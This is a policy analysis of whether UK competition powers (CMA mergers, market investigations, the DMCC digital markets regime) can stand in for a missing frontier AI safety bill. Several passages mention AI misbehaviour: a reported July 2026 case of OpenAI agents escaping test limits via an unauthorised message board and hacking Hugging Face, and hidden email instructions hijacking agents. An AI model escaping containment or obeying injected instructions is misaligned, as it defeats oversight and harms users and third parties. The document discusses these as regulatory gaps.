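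The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* supported the vast majority of the government's proposed reforms. According to Gordons' *CMA Responds to DBT's Consultation on Refining the UK's Competition Regime* (2026), the CMA wanted at least half of those deciding a merger to be non-executives or outside experts. The consumer group Which? (2026) thought the government had not made a persuasive case. In the House of Lords, a speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026) warned that removing the panel could make decisions less independent.

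The critics have a point because, although ministers appoint both the panel members and the board, the board also runs the CMA and has to show that it is following the government's growth agenda. In January 2025 ministers replaced the board's chair with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. A board committee might decide an AI merger just as fairly as a panel would, but people would have more reason to suspect that ministers' wish for American investment had affected the decision.

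The government went ahead anyway. Menon (2026) reported on 13 May 2026 that it would introduce a Competition Reform Bill to give the board a role in these decisions. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the bill would limit market reviews to between 18 and 24 months. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted highly critical feedback on several of the proposals, including the new decision-making model. At the end of October, the department was still analysing the responses, according to its consultation page. The panel keeps its role until Parliament changes the law.

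### When ministers may step in

Ministers already have a direct role in a few mergers. Under the Enterprise Act, the Secretary of State can issue a public interest intervention notice and take over the final decision. The CMA still reports on the merger's effect on competition, and the minister must accept those findings. But the minister can still block a merger that doesn't harm competition or allow one that does. In 2008 the government let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, a failing bank, despite competition concerns, because it feared for the financial system.

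The minister cannot choose just any reason. The current list of public interest considerations covers:

- the accurate presentation of news and free expression of opinion in news media, which since 2025 has included online publications;
- a sufficient plurality of views in news media, and of the people who control media companies;
- the range and quality of broadcasting, and broadcasters' commitment to proper standards;
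- the stability of the UK financial system;
- the UK's ability to combat public health emergencies and limit their effects.

AI safety is not one of the listed grounds. A minister might just be able to use the last ground if a foreign buyer wanted an AI company that Britain relied on to develop vaccines, but that ground protects the country's capacity to respond to an emergency and does not cover the general risks of AI models.

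But the list is easier to change than most law. The Secretary of State can add a consideration by order, with Parliament's approval, and can intervene on a new ground first and seek approval afterwards. The government added financial stability for the Lloyds merger and public health during the pandemic in 2020. It could add AI safety without a frontier AI bill. A minister could then block a merger or attach conditions to it because the merger would make dangerous models more likely.

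This would be a real but narrow gain. The minister would still generally need a relevant merger situation, which the CMA did not find in four of its five AI cases. The power would not reach a developer that was not merging. It would also give the decision to the minister, whereas one purpose of the promised bill was to make AISI independent of ministers.

#### National security

National security used to be on the same list. Since January 2022 it has had its own law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, under which a minister, not the CMA, reviews acquisitions. There is no minimum turnover or share of supply, and gaining material influence over a company's policy is enough to allow a review. The minister can also review acquisitions of assets, including technology, when no business is being sold. In 2022 the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing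 vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

Buyers must get approval in advance for some acquisitions, mostly purchases of more than 25% of the shares or votes in companies that work in sensitive fields in the UK. Without approval, the deal is legally void. The 2021 regulations listed 17 such fields, including AI, but defined AI by a few uses: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A frontier model that finds holes in software plausibly falls under cyber security. Where the definition does not apply, the minister can still call in a deal, and can often do so years later.

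AI safety can come under this Act when it is also a matter of national security, which the Act does not define. Suppose an investor with links to a hostile state wanted to buy a quarter of a British developer whose model could hack into power stations. The minister could forbid the purchase, or allow it only if the investor had no access to the model or to the staff who test its safeguards. The minister might also intervene if a buyer planned to remove the safeguards altogether.

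But the risk has to arise from the acquisition, so the Act protects Britain much better from dangerous owners than from dangerous models. If the same developer released the same model with poor safeguards but had no new investor, the minister could not use the Act to stop the release, however serious the threat. Many safety problems, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, also fall well short of threatening national security.

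### Investigating a whole market

A market investigation requires no merger or wrongdoing. The CMA, or a sector regulator such as Ofcom, can refer a market for investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of the market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. The feature might be a high barrier to entry, a contract that makes it expensive to leave, or customers' inability to compare products. The panel members then decide whether competition is adversely affected. If it is, they must look for as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable, and they can also address the resulting harm to customers, including lower quality.

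These powers are strong. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, told the airport operator BAA to sell three of its airports, even though BAA had not broken the law. The commission had found that airports under one owner did not compete with each other as they should.

The CMA could in principle investigate the market for frontier models. If it found that buyers could not tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and that developers competed less on safety as a result, it might order developers to publish test results in a standard form. This is probably the best route in the Enterprise Act to general rules for developers that are not merging with anyone. But an investigation takes about a year and a half, often longer, and developers would release several new generations of models in that time. The CMA would also be examining models already on the market, and a risk to bystanders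 would not in itself be an adverse effect on competition.

The closest the CMA has come is its investigation of cloud services, which Ofcom referred to it in October 2023. Frontier developers need huge amounts of computing power, and many rent it from the same few companies that sell cloud services to everyone else. In its provisional findings of January 2025, the CMA treated computing with specialised AI chips as a separate market and found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in it. It cited these findings in the Microsoft/OpenAI decision. Access to leading AI models had so far had little effect on customers' choice of cloud provider, but the CMA thought that it might in future.

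In its final decision on 31 July 2025, the CMA found an adverse effect on competition. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the UK market for cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between the services helped keep customers where they were. Microsoft also made it more expensive to run some of its software on rivals' clouds. The investigation was about the terms on which companies rent computing power, so the CMA had no reason to consider whether the models developers built with it were safe.

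The panel members ended their investigation after almost 22 months without issuing any orders. They recommended that the CMA use its newer digital markets powers to consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status, which would let the CMA set rules for each company's cloud business and adjust them as the market changed.

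## What can the digital markets regime require of an AI developer?

The CMA has not taken up the panel's recommendation. On 31 March 2026 it instead announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, and its board decided not to prioritise investigating Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and expected people to ask whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers.

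Those powers come from Part 1 of the DMCC Act. The CMA can give a firm strategic market status (SMS) for a specific digital activity, such as web search, even if the firm has not broken any law or bought another company. By December 2026 the CMA had designated only Google and Apple, and neither for its AI models.

### The tests for designation

Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can designate a firm only if the firm's whole group has a turnover of more than £25 billion a year worldwide, or more than £1 billion a year from UK users and customers. Turnover from all the group's activities counts, so Google DeepMind easily meets this test as part of Alphabet, while an independent developer must meet it on its own sales. The CMA estimates turnover for the latest 12 months it can measure, or for the 12 months before that if the figure was higher. Ministers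 can change both thresholds with Parliament's approval.

The CMA must then describe a digital activity. This can be almost any internet service or digital content, free or paid, or anything the firm does to provide it. Training a model might count, since a developer trains a model to offer it to customers. The CMA can also treat several activities as one if they serve a similar purpose or work together. The activity must be linked to the UK, and having a significant number of UK users is enough.

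The hardest test is whether the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity. The CMA must look at least five years ahead and take account of foreseeable developments, but it does not have to prove that the firm's power will last that long. According to the Act's explanatory notes, which the CMA quotes in its Google decision, the power must be "neither small nor transient". The CMA also does not have to define a market formally by working out which products customers would accept as substitutes, as it often does in merger cases.

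Finally, the firm must have a position of strategic significance, which means meeting at least one of four conditions:

- it has achieved significant size or scale in the activity;
- a significant number of other businesses use the activity in their own work;
- its position would allow it to extend its market power to a range of other activities;
- its position allows it to determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave.

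None of these tests depends on how dangerous a firm's products are, so a large firm with a harmless model might meet them when a small developer with an exceptionally dangerous one would not.

The CMA has nine months to investigate and must consult the public before it decides. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate the firm. A designation lasts five years, though the CMA can end it early. The group that decides already resembles the board committees the government wants for merger cases. The CMA page *Google's general search and search advertising services* lists five decision-makers for the Google search case: Cardell, another CMA executive, two non-executive directors and one panel member.

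### What a conduct requirement may do

Designation imposes no rules on how a firm must treat its users. For that the CMA has to set a conduct requirement, after another public consultation. It must consider the requirement proportionate for at least one of three purposes, all of which the DMCC Act defines by reference to "users or potential users" of the activity:

- **Fair dealing:** they are "treated fairly" and can deal with the firm "on reasonable terms".
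- **Open choices:** they can "choose freely and easily" between the firm's services and those of other companies.
- **Trust and transparency:** they have the information they need to understand the firm's services and "make properly informed decisions" about using them.

The requirement must also be of a permitted type. Part 1 of the Act lists 13 of them. The CMA may oblige a designated firm to:

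- trade on fair and reasonable terms;
- handle users' complaints and disputes effectively;
- give users clear and accurate information about the activity;
- explain changes that are likely to affect users materially, and give reasonable notice of them;
- present options and default settings so that users can decide in their own best interests.

It may also prevent the firm from:

- discriminating against certain users;
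- treating its own products more favourably than other companies' products;
- using its other businesses to strengthen its position in the designated activity;
- requiring or encouraging users of one product to take its other products too;
- restricting interoperability, which is the ability of other companies' products to work with its own;
- restricting whether or how people can use the activity;
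- using data unfairly;
- restricting users' ability to use other companies' products.

The duty to give information offers the most for safety. If the CMA had designated a developer's chatbot, it could plausibly require the developer to tell users how often the chatbot gives wrong medical advice, or to warn a hospital before replacing the model that the hospital's booking system depends on. Both rules would help the model's users. A rule meant only to protect other people from those users would be much harder to justify. A rule on testing models before release would have to fit the same purposes and types.

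One item on the list could work against safety. A developer whose model refuses to help with hacking is restricting how people can use the model. The CMA is unlikely to object to that, but a security company whose account the developer had closed might ask it to. The CMA could include an exception for reasonable safeguards when it sets a requirement. Otherwise the developer would have to rely on a defence in the DMCC Act, under which the CMA must drop an investigation if the conduct benefits users or potential users enough to outweigh the harm to competition. The developer must also show that it could not achieve those benefits in another way. Because the defence counts only benefits to users, the developer might struggle to rely on the benefit to patients of a hospital that its model would otherwise have helped to attack.

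Ministers can amend the list of permitted types by regulations, if Parliament approves. They could, for instance, add a duty to admit outside testers. But they cannot change the three purposes this way, so the CMA would still have to justify each use of the new duty by its benefit to users.

### Stronger measures and penalties

If conduct requirements are not enough, the CMA can make a pro-competition intervention. SCL's *Digital markets and competition law sections of DMCC Act in force* (2024) explains that the CMA must first investigate and find that something about the designated activity is having an adverse effect on competition, which is much the same test as in a market investigation. It can then recommend action by another public body or issue its own order. An order can go as far as making a firm sell part of its business, so in principle it could separate a company's AI assistant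 from the rest of the company. So far the CMA has relied on conduct requirements and voluntary commitments, including commitments from Apple and Google about their mobile platforms.

Unlike other buyers, designated firms must also report a planned deal to the CMA before completing it if it costs at least £25 million and brings their holding to 15% or more of the shares or votes in a company with a UK connection. This would help the CMA spot investments in AI developers early, though Google's original 10% stake in Anthropic would have been below the 15% threshold.

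The CMA can demand information from a designated firm and require it to perform a specified demonstration or test. This power sounds similar to AISI's work, but the CMA may use it only for its digital markets functions, such as checking whether a search engine ranks its owner's products too highly. Its staff are also not the right people to assess whether a model can design a pathogen.

When the CMA suspects that a firm has breached a conduct requirement, it has six months to investigate and decide. It can order the firm to stop, to prevent a repeat and to deal with the damage. During the investigation, it can make an interim order on several grounds, including protecting the public interest. This ground is broader than any of the three purposes, but the CMA can use it only when it suspects a breach of an existing requirement.

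The CMA can fine a firm that breaks a requirement up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, the CMA's usual maximum, and up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day the breach continues. The law firm Steptoe points out that businesses can enforce the rules too, because the Act lets anyone who suffers loss from a breach sue for damages or an injunction. AISI's agreements with developers carry no comparable fines or rights to sue.

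### Google: AI in search, but not Gemini

The CMA's first case under the regime involved a frontier AI developer, Google, but concerned its search engine. On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) put Google's share of UK general searches at more than 90%. Bing, its largest traditional rival, had less than 5%, and no such rival had gained much ground on Google in at least 15 years. More than 200,000 businesses together spent over £10 billion on Google's search adverts in a year.

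The CMA decided that Google's search service includes both AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above or among the ordinary search results, and AI Mode is a tab in Google Search where people can get longer answers. The CMA included them because they are an integral part of what Google gives people who search, and Google had itself publicly described AI Overviews as an evolution of search. Google did not resist, and told the CMA that AI Overviews were not a separable service because it generates them with search technology in response to searches.

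#### Why the CMA left Gemini out

The Gemini assistant, which has its own app and website, was harder to classify. Google's frontier models answer people's questions there too, and some of the answers look just like search results. The CMA first suggested that Gemini might fall within the designation when it used Google's search systems, but changed its mind after looking at how Google provides the assistant and how people use it.

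Google said that Gemini uses Google Search for only a minority of prompts. When it does, it sends a query, receives the results and combines them with other material to write its own answer. The CMA concluded that Gemini was in this respect a customer of Google Search, and that this connection was not enough to make it a search engine.

The evidence on use was mixed. In a survey for the CMA, between 5% and 9% of consumers used AI assistants frequently or most often for certain searches, such as finding a product or a particular website. In separate interviews, users of assistants said they expected to use them more for this kind of task, but all of them still used ordinary search engines too, sometimes to check the assistant's answers. All queries to five leading assistants together equalled between 5% and 10% of the number sent to Google Search. Queries to Gemini, excluding those from business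 users, equalled less than 1%.

The CMA therefore left Gemini out "at this point in time". Several publishers' groups disagreed, while Which? supported the decision. The decision was reasonable on the evidence from mid-2025, but that evidence is now more than a year old, and Google announced in May 2026 that it would build AI further into its search engine.

#### What could change

The CMA gave three examples of developments that might lead it to reconsider: more people using Gemini to search, changes in what they use it for, and closer technical links between Gemini and Google Search. It promised to consult the public before adding Gemini, though the law did not require a consultation.

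In its response to the proposed decision, Google (2025) complained of "unknown and unknowable criteria". It wanted the CMA to return to the question only if the key facts changed, for example if Google combined Gemini with Search in its branding, access and business model, and Gemini became the leading assistant. The CMA rightly refused to commit to this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, had told it that Google could easily alter some of the features that had kept Gemini out. Google could therefore choose whether to meet a fixed test based on branding.

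Even if the CMA did add Gemini, it could cover only the assistant's use for search and search advertising, not its use to write software or plan a chemistry experiment. To designate Google for AI assistants in general, the CMA would have to run another investigation. Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA’s first round of SMS designations* notes that the CMA can start a further investigation at any time during the five years, and can use it to consider similar or connected activities.

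In the meantime, the CMA can still influence Gemini through requirements on Google's search business that affect other products. For instance, it can stop Google from using its search engine to favour Gemini over ChatGPT. Such a rule would protect rival developers, however good or bad their safeguards are.

### The publisher rule

The CMA set its first conduct requirement on 3 June 2026, almost 17 months after it opened the search case. The requirement was also the first binding UK rule of its kind on how a frontier developer uses other people's content. News publishers had long let Google copy their pages because its search engine sent readers back to them. When an AI Overview answers a reader's question on the results page, the reader may never visit the newspaper that supplied the facts. Yet few publishers could risk leaving Google Search in protest.

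According to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must now:

- give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI;
- explain clearly how it uses that content;
- give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features;
- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach it;
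- explain its approach to attribution.

The controls cover AI Overviews and similar features. After consultation, the CMA extended them to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to improve or adapt it. Google has nine months to make all the changes, and in the first year it must publish a compliance report every six months. Steptoe adds that Google may not demote publishers in its ordinary search results for refusing.

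The requirement does not make Google pay publishers. They may be able to charge more for something they can now withhold, but they will have to negotiate the price themselves. Under the DMCC Act's final offer mechanism, the CMA can settle a payment dispute by asking each side for the terms it considers fair and choosing one of the two offers. It can do this only if the firm has broken an enforcement order by failing to agree fair terms and no other digital markets power would fix the problem in reasonable time. Publishers would therefore have to wait a while for any payment secured this way. The Professional Publishers Association also complained that its members might have to make one broad choice for all of Google's AI search features.

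The requirement does little to address the risks of frontier models. Better attribution may help readers check a doubtful answer. If an AI Overview gives twice the safe dose of a medicine, for example, a clear link to a health website might prevent harm. But the requirement neither obliges Google to make Overviews accurate nor limits what its models can do. Letting publishers opt out may even make the answers worse, if the most careful ones withdraw.

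However, the requirement shows that the CMA can order a frontier developer to change how it uses data in an AI product, explain itself and report regularly on its compliance. A safety regulator would want similar powers.

Two more requirements followed on 17 June. Google must rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and it must let people transfer their search data to other companies for free. The CMA began consulting in September on new proposals to give users more choice between search services, according to its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*.

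### Microsoft, Copilot and its rivals

The Microsoft case is closer to the market for AI assistants. The CMA announced an investigation in March, formally opened it in May 2026, and on 16 October proposed to designate Microsoft for its "business software ecosystem". Salvador (2026) reported in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that more than a million UK businesses and public bodies use the products. The CMA is concerned that Microsoft makes it too difficult for customers to switch, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

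AI gives Microsoft a new way to benefit from the wide use of its office software, because its Copilot assistant can work inside programs that workers already have open all day. Suppose a law firm uses Word and Outlook but prefers Claude to Copilot. It may still choose Copilot if Claude doesn't work properly with those programs, or if Copilot comes in the same package as Word at little extra cost. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reported that the CMA was looking at both the bundling of Microsoft's products and the position of Copilot's rivals.

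The CMA wants those rivals to have better access. Its *Invitation to comment* says Britain would gain most where AI assistants can "integrate easily with existing IT workflows". The CMA also expected a shift to AI agents to make the tools much more powerful. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) lists bundling and easier integration for other developers among the areas for possible action.

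OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the obvious beneficiaries of a rule requiring Microsoft to open its software. The CMA would be using its strongest new powers to help frontier developers get their agents into more offices. That may be good for competition, but it is an odd substitute for a law meant to restrain those developers. An agent with access to a company's email can also leak it, for example if someone hides instructions in a message the agent reads. Microsoft would no doubt object to the rule on these grounds, both because the risk is real and because the objection serves its interests. The CMA would have to consider the risk when deciding whether the rule was proportionate.

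None of this has yet led to any obligation for Microsoft. The consultation closed in November, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. If it designates Microsoft, the CMA will still have to consult on each conduct requirement.

### Could the CMA designate ChatGPT or Claude today?

Google and Microsoft come within the regime because of businesses they built before the current AI boom. In *A new regime to regulate digital markets in the UK* (2025), Macfarlanes expected enforcement to focus on Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Amazon. That list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but nothing in the Act excludes them.

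The first obstacle is turnover. The CMA can designate a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic only if its annual sales exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion from UK users and customers, however many people use its free chatbot. A developer that sold only subscriptions at £20 a month would need about 4.2 million paying subscribers in Britain to pass the UK threshold, ignoring tax. Sales to businesses would reduce that number. Microsoft's turnover would count towards OpenAI's only if OpenAI belonged to Microsoft's group, and Microsoft's stake of about 27% almost certainly does not make it a member.

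If the turnover is high enough, the next steps are easy. ChatGPT and Claude are internet services with British users. The CMA would have to decide how to describe the activity, which for OpenAI might be the provision of AI assistants to the public. ChatGPT received between one and two billion queries from the UK in June 2025, or roughly half a query to one query per person per day, compared with five to ten for Google Search. The CMA called ChatGPT the market leader among AI assistants. Fewer than a quarter of regular assistant users used Gemini, and fewer than a quarter used Copilot. This should be enough for strategic significance, which requires only one of the four conditions.

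Market power would be much harder to show. The CMA described the AI assistant sector as "relatively small, nascent, and highly dynamic". In Google's case, it could point to 15 years in which no traditional rival had seriously threatened the company. ChatGPT has existed for only four years, so the CMA would have to forecast its position over a longer period than that. ChatGPT users can open a Gemini account in a minute and ask both assistants the same question. ChatGPT also competes with Google, which can promote its own assistant through its search engine and Android phones. The CMA found that Google's control of such routes to users can hold back AI assistants.

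There is a reasonable case for designation, because an assistant that remembers years of conversations may be hard to leave. If ChatGPT kept its lead as assistants matured and became the place where people shop, book travel and run their businesses, the CMA might well find OpenAI's market power entrenched. The CMA would need newer usage figures than those from June 2025 to decide this. On the published evidence, though, OpenAI would have a good chance of defeating a designation.

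Anthropic is a less likely candidate, at least for a consumer assistant. When the CMA added up queries to AI assistants in 2025, it counted ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Meta AI and Gemini, but not Claude. The CMA might do better with a different activity, such as supplying models to businesses or helping programmers write software. If many British companies depend on Claude for that work, Anthropic could meet the test of strategic significance. But the CMA would still have to show that those companies could not readily move to OpenAI or Google, and many business customers can send the same task to several developers' models.

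AI agents could strengthen the case against any of these companies, because a developer whose agent chose a customer's shop or insurer would have considerable influence over other businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that the CMA and other regulators are considering whether the SMS powers could apply to agents, which is still well short of opening a case.

Delay would also be a problem. If the CMA opened an investigation into ChatGPT in early December 2026, it would have until September 2027 to decide whether to designate OpenAI. The law would let it consult on conduct requirements during the investigation, so the first could follow soon after designation. But at the pace of the Google search case, the CMA would set the first requirement in late April 2028, and OpenAI might have until January 2029 to comply.

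## How much of the missing bill do these powers replace?

The CMA's powers replace very little of the bill. The bill's main purpose was to give AISI a legal right to test the most powerful models. The CMA cannot test models for danger or make developers give access to people who can. It does have some powers that the bill, as reported, would not have created, such as the power to fine a company that misleads customers about how safe its product is.

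The table compares five functions. Ministers' remarks and press reports about the bill covered only two of them, testing and AISI's access. The other three come from the list of gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November 2026.

| Function | What the bill would have done, as reported | What the CMA can do | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Made developers hand over large models for testing | Demand test results that bear on one of its cases; make a designated firm run a test for digital markets purposes | Tests for dangerous capabilities, including how long testers get |
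| AISI's access to models | Made the existing agreements binding | Nothing directly; it can share information with AISI only for limited purposes | All of AISI's access |
| Incident reporting | No duty reported | Ask about an incident that bears on a case | Reporting of most incidents that cyber or data protection law does not cover |
| Delaying or stopping a release | No power reported | Block a merger; stop a breach of consumer law or of a conduct requirement | Holding back a model because it is dangerous |
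| Models used only inside a company | Unclear | Ask about them if they bear on a case | Containment, monitoring and outside checks |

### Testing and access

Suppose a developer tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers. If the CMA suspects that this claim is misleading, it can demand the developer's test results. Those results cover only what the developer thought to try, so AISI would want several weeks to test the chatbot itself, including a version without safeguards.

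When the CMA orders a designated firm to run a test, section 71 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives CMA staff a power of access to supervise it. If Google claimed it could not show publishers' links more clearly in AI Mode without slowing its answers, the CMA could make Google demonstrate this. The CMA could not use the same power to find out whether Gemini can hack into a bank, because the answer would not help it regulate Google's search business.

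Nor can the CMA make AISI independent of ministers, as the bill was meant to do.

### What the CMA may ask, and whom it may tell

The CMA's strongest substitute for part of the bill is its power to demand information. Under section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, it can require any person, not just a designated firm, to give it information that it considers relevant to its digital markets functions. For example, if the CMA were deciding whether to make Microsoft open Word and Outlook to rival assistants, Microsoft might object that hidden instructions in an email could hijack a rival's agent. The CMA could then require Anthropic to produce figures on how often this happens to Claude. If Anthropic refused without a reasonable excuse, the CMA could fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover.

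A developer can't avoid such a request by keeping its documents in California. McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* that the CMA can send requests abroad to anyone who is under a competition investigation, is party to a merger or has a "UK connection", and can obtain information from foreign servers. BMW and Volkswagen resisted similar requests under an older law until the Court of Appeal ruled for the CMA in January 2024. The business committee is too gloomy, at least about information, when it describes the American and Chinese firms that build most of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

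These powers are limited because each is tied to a particular function. The CMA can ask about safety tests if the answer would help it decide a merger, a consumer case or a digital markets question, but not simply because a model sounds dangerous. An official who wants to know what OpenAI's next model can do therefore needs a relevant case first. The CMA also has a general function of keeping markets under review, but it carries no power to compel answers.

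If Anthropic's figures were alarming, the CMA could not freely show them to AISI. Part 9 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* generally forbids the CMA to disclose information about a business that it has obtained through its work, for as long as the business exists, and an official who breaks this rule commits a crime. Anthropic could consent to the disclosure, but the exchange would then once again depend on the developer's agreement.

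Without consent, the CMA could rely on section 241, which lets it disclose information to help it carry out its own functions. It could give AISI the figures and ask whether the threat to people's email was serious enough to justify Microsoft's objection. AISI could then pass the figures on only with the CMA's agreement and for the same purpose. This would be a sensible way for the CMA to get expertise it lacks, but it would only help with the CMA's case.

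AISI would need the CMA to share information to support AISI's work. Section 241 lets the CMA share information to help another body carry out its functions, but only functions that body has under the Enterprise Act or certain other legislation. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has such functions. AISI has none, because Parliament has never passed a law setting out what it does. The lack of a bill therefore leaves AISI without powers of its own and makes it harder for a regulator that has powers to help it.

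Before it discloses anything, the CMA must also consider under section 244 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* whether disclosure would be against the public interest, whether it might significantly harm the company's legitimate business interests, and how far it is necessary. The CMA would need to take particular care on all of these points with a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A short Act that gave AISI statutory functions and added it to the list of permitted recipients would remove the main legal obstacle, though the CMA would still need a case to obtain the information.

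### Incidents, releases and models kept in-house

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They also hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident to Narayan in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) and asked him what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate.

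Competition law does not require a developer to report an incident like this to the CMA. The CMA could have asked OpenAI about the incident while investigating, say, whether OpenAI misled customers about the security of its agents, but only if it had already heard about the incident. Mandatory reporting is meant to tell the authorities about incidents they would not otherwise have known to ask about.

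The hack also shows why developers' internal use of models matters. The agents were still being tested when they did their damage, so a check just before public release would have come too late. It is unclear whether the 2024 bill would have helped. If its duty to hand over models had covered only those a developer planned to release, a company could have used a dangerous model in its own research for months without showing it to AISI.

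The CMA has some reach over internal models. A designated digital activity includes what a firm does to provide its service, so if Google used an unreleased model to rank search results, the CMA could ask how the model worked and set rules to protect people who use the search engine. But those rules could not address the risk of the model escaping.

The CMA has strong powers to block companies' conduct, but they rarely apply to the release of a dangerous model. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and order it to stop, without going to court first. It can also act before a breach if it thinks one is likely. If a developer were about to sell an agent with a false promise that it never spends money without permission, the CMA could block the promise, but the developer could often still launch the agent after correcting its advertising. The CMA would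 find it much harder to stop a dangerous model that its developer had described honestly.

No other regulator has a general power to stop a release either. In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Narayan which UK regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design. He mentioned only the data protection rules on automated decisions, and did not mention the CMA. He said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

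Other laws cover parts of the gap, but none gives AISI a right to test a model. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should help the government learn about AI cyber incidents, mostly those involving essential services. When the business committee opened its inquiry into AI safety in October, it said it would assess the bill's protections against evidence on testing and incident reporting, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Online Safety Act 2023 covers chatbots that let users interact with each other or that search the live web. Narayan told the human rights committee that other chatbots might fall outside the Act, so the government had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them in. The government had also clarified developers' criminal liability for models that can create child sexual abuse material. Under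 data protection law, a company must usually report a leak of personal data within 72 hours.

### The government's case for existing regulators

Narayan's evidence in February sets out the government's case for its approach most fully. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, rather like statistics, and that the law works better when it deals with specific harms. An employer that discriminates against women breaks equality law whether it uses a neural network or a spreadsheet. A new AI law could therefore duplicate existing duties, and regulators that know a sector are often better at judging how much harm a mistake could do there.

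He added that AISI complements these regulators by examining models before release and helping developers reduce the risks. He called its pre-release access "unparalleled globally" and said he had seen no reason to reform its institutional design, though he would keep the question under review. The government also wanted its approach to be adaptable, because it thought fixed rules might not suit such a fast-changing technology. He cited the chatbot gap in online safety law as an example of a specific problem that the government could find and deal with quickly.

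The month before, the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year (Kendall and Kyle, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). The regulators cover sectors such as life sciences, financial services and law. The request might make them more active, but it gave them no new powers.

This approach has clear merit where a regulated business uses AI in its work. A bank's regulator can judge a tool that decides on mortgages without knowing whether the underlying model could also design a virus. But the government had little basis for its confidence that it could find and close the gaps. When Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had analysed regulatory gaps for AI, he said he had not seen one review that covered them all, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed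 their own.

Later events also weakened Narayan's argument about AISI. Within eight months the government had to spend several weeks securing the access he had described as unparalleled. In his September letter to Byrne, he wrote that the government was still examining how existing institutions and the regulatory framework needed to respond to AI. He was more open to reform than in his February evidence, but did not commit to any.

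The government missed the 14 November deadline for its formal reply to the human rights committee, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners complained to the Prime Minister about the delay. According to Business Quarter, the eventual reply stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. The government's position on who should regulate AI had changed little since February.

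### The case for regulating the model

The committee had argued for something quite different in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026). It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and none to coordinate them. It also thought large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the companies that deploy their models, which are often weaker and less able to find or prevent the harm.

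Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all use the same model, and it sometimes reveals to one user what another has told it. Their regulators can tell each of them to stop using it or to add protections. But the school probably can't inspect the model and the bank can't retrain it, while the developer might be able to fix the fault for all three at once. If the law places duties only on the organisations using the model, three regulators may have to deal with the same fault without being able to order the developer to repair it.

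The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), makes the gap before release explicit. Regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, or to prevent their release if the risks are unacceptable. The committee called for a bill that would:

- require due diligence from everyone in the supply chain, including developers, according to their role and the gravity of the risk;
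- require prior approval for some systems with a high risk of harming human rights;
- ban some uses outright;
- create a single, independent AI oversight body with power to punish wrongdoing.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations. They go well beyond the modest bill of 2024 and have a different focus, since the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. A regulator built for those problems would still need expertise like AISI's to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

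The Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, had made a similar criticism of the government's approach in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). The report found that existing regulators covered large parts of the economy only partly or not at all. In recruitment and employment, for example, it was unclear who would apply the government's AI principles. The report also recommended mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models. The government's approach has since become more active in places, but a plan from each of 19 regulators cannot cover an area that none of them is responsible for.

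Narayan is right that the danger often depends on how people use a model. A model that drafts birthday messages harmlessly may do harm when it decides who gets benefits. Strict rules on every model would burden many harmless uses, and the committee itself wanted lighter requirements for low-risk systems. But rules on use only work if a regulator can supervise the user. Criminal gangs will not submit impact assessments, and a model that escapes during a test has no deployer outside the company. These are among the most serious cases for frontier models, and the ones where Britain most needs duties on developers.

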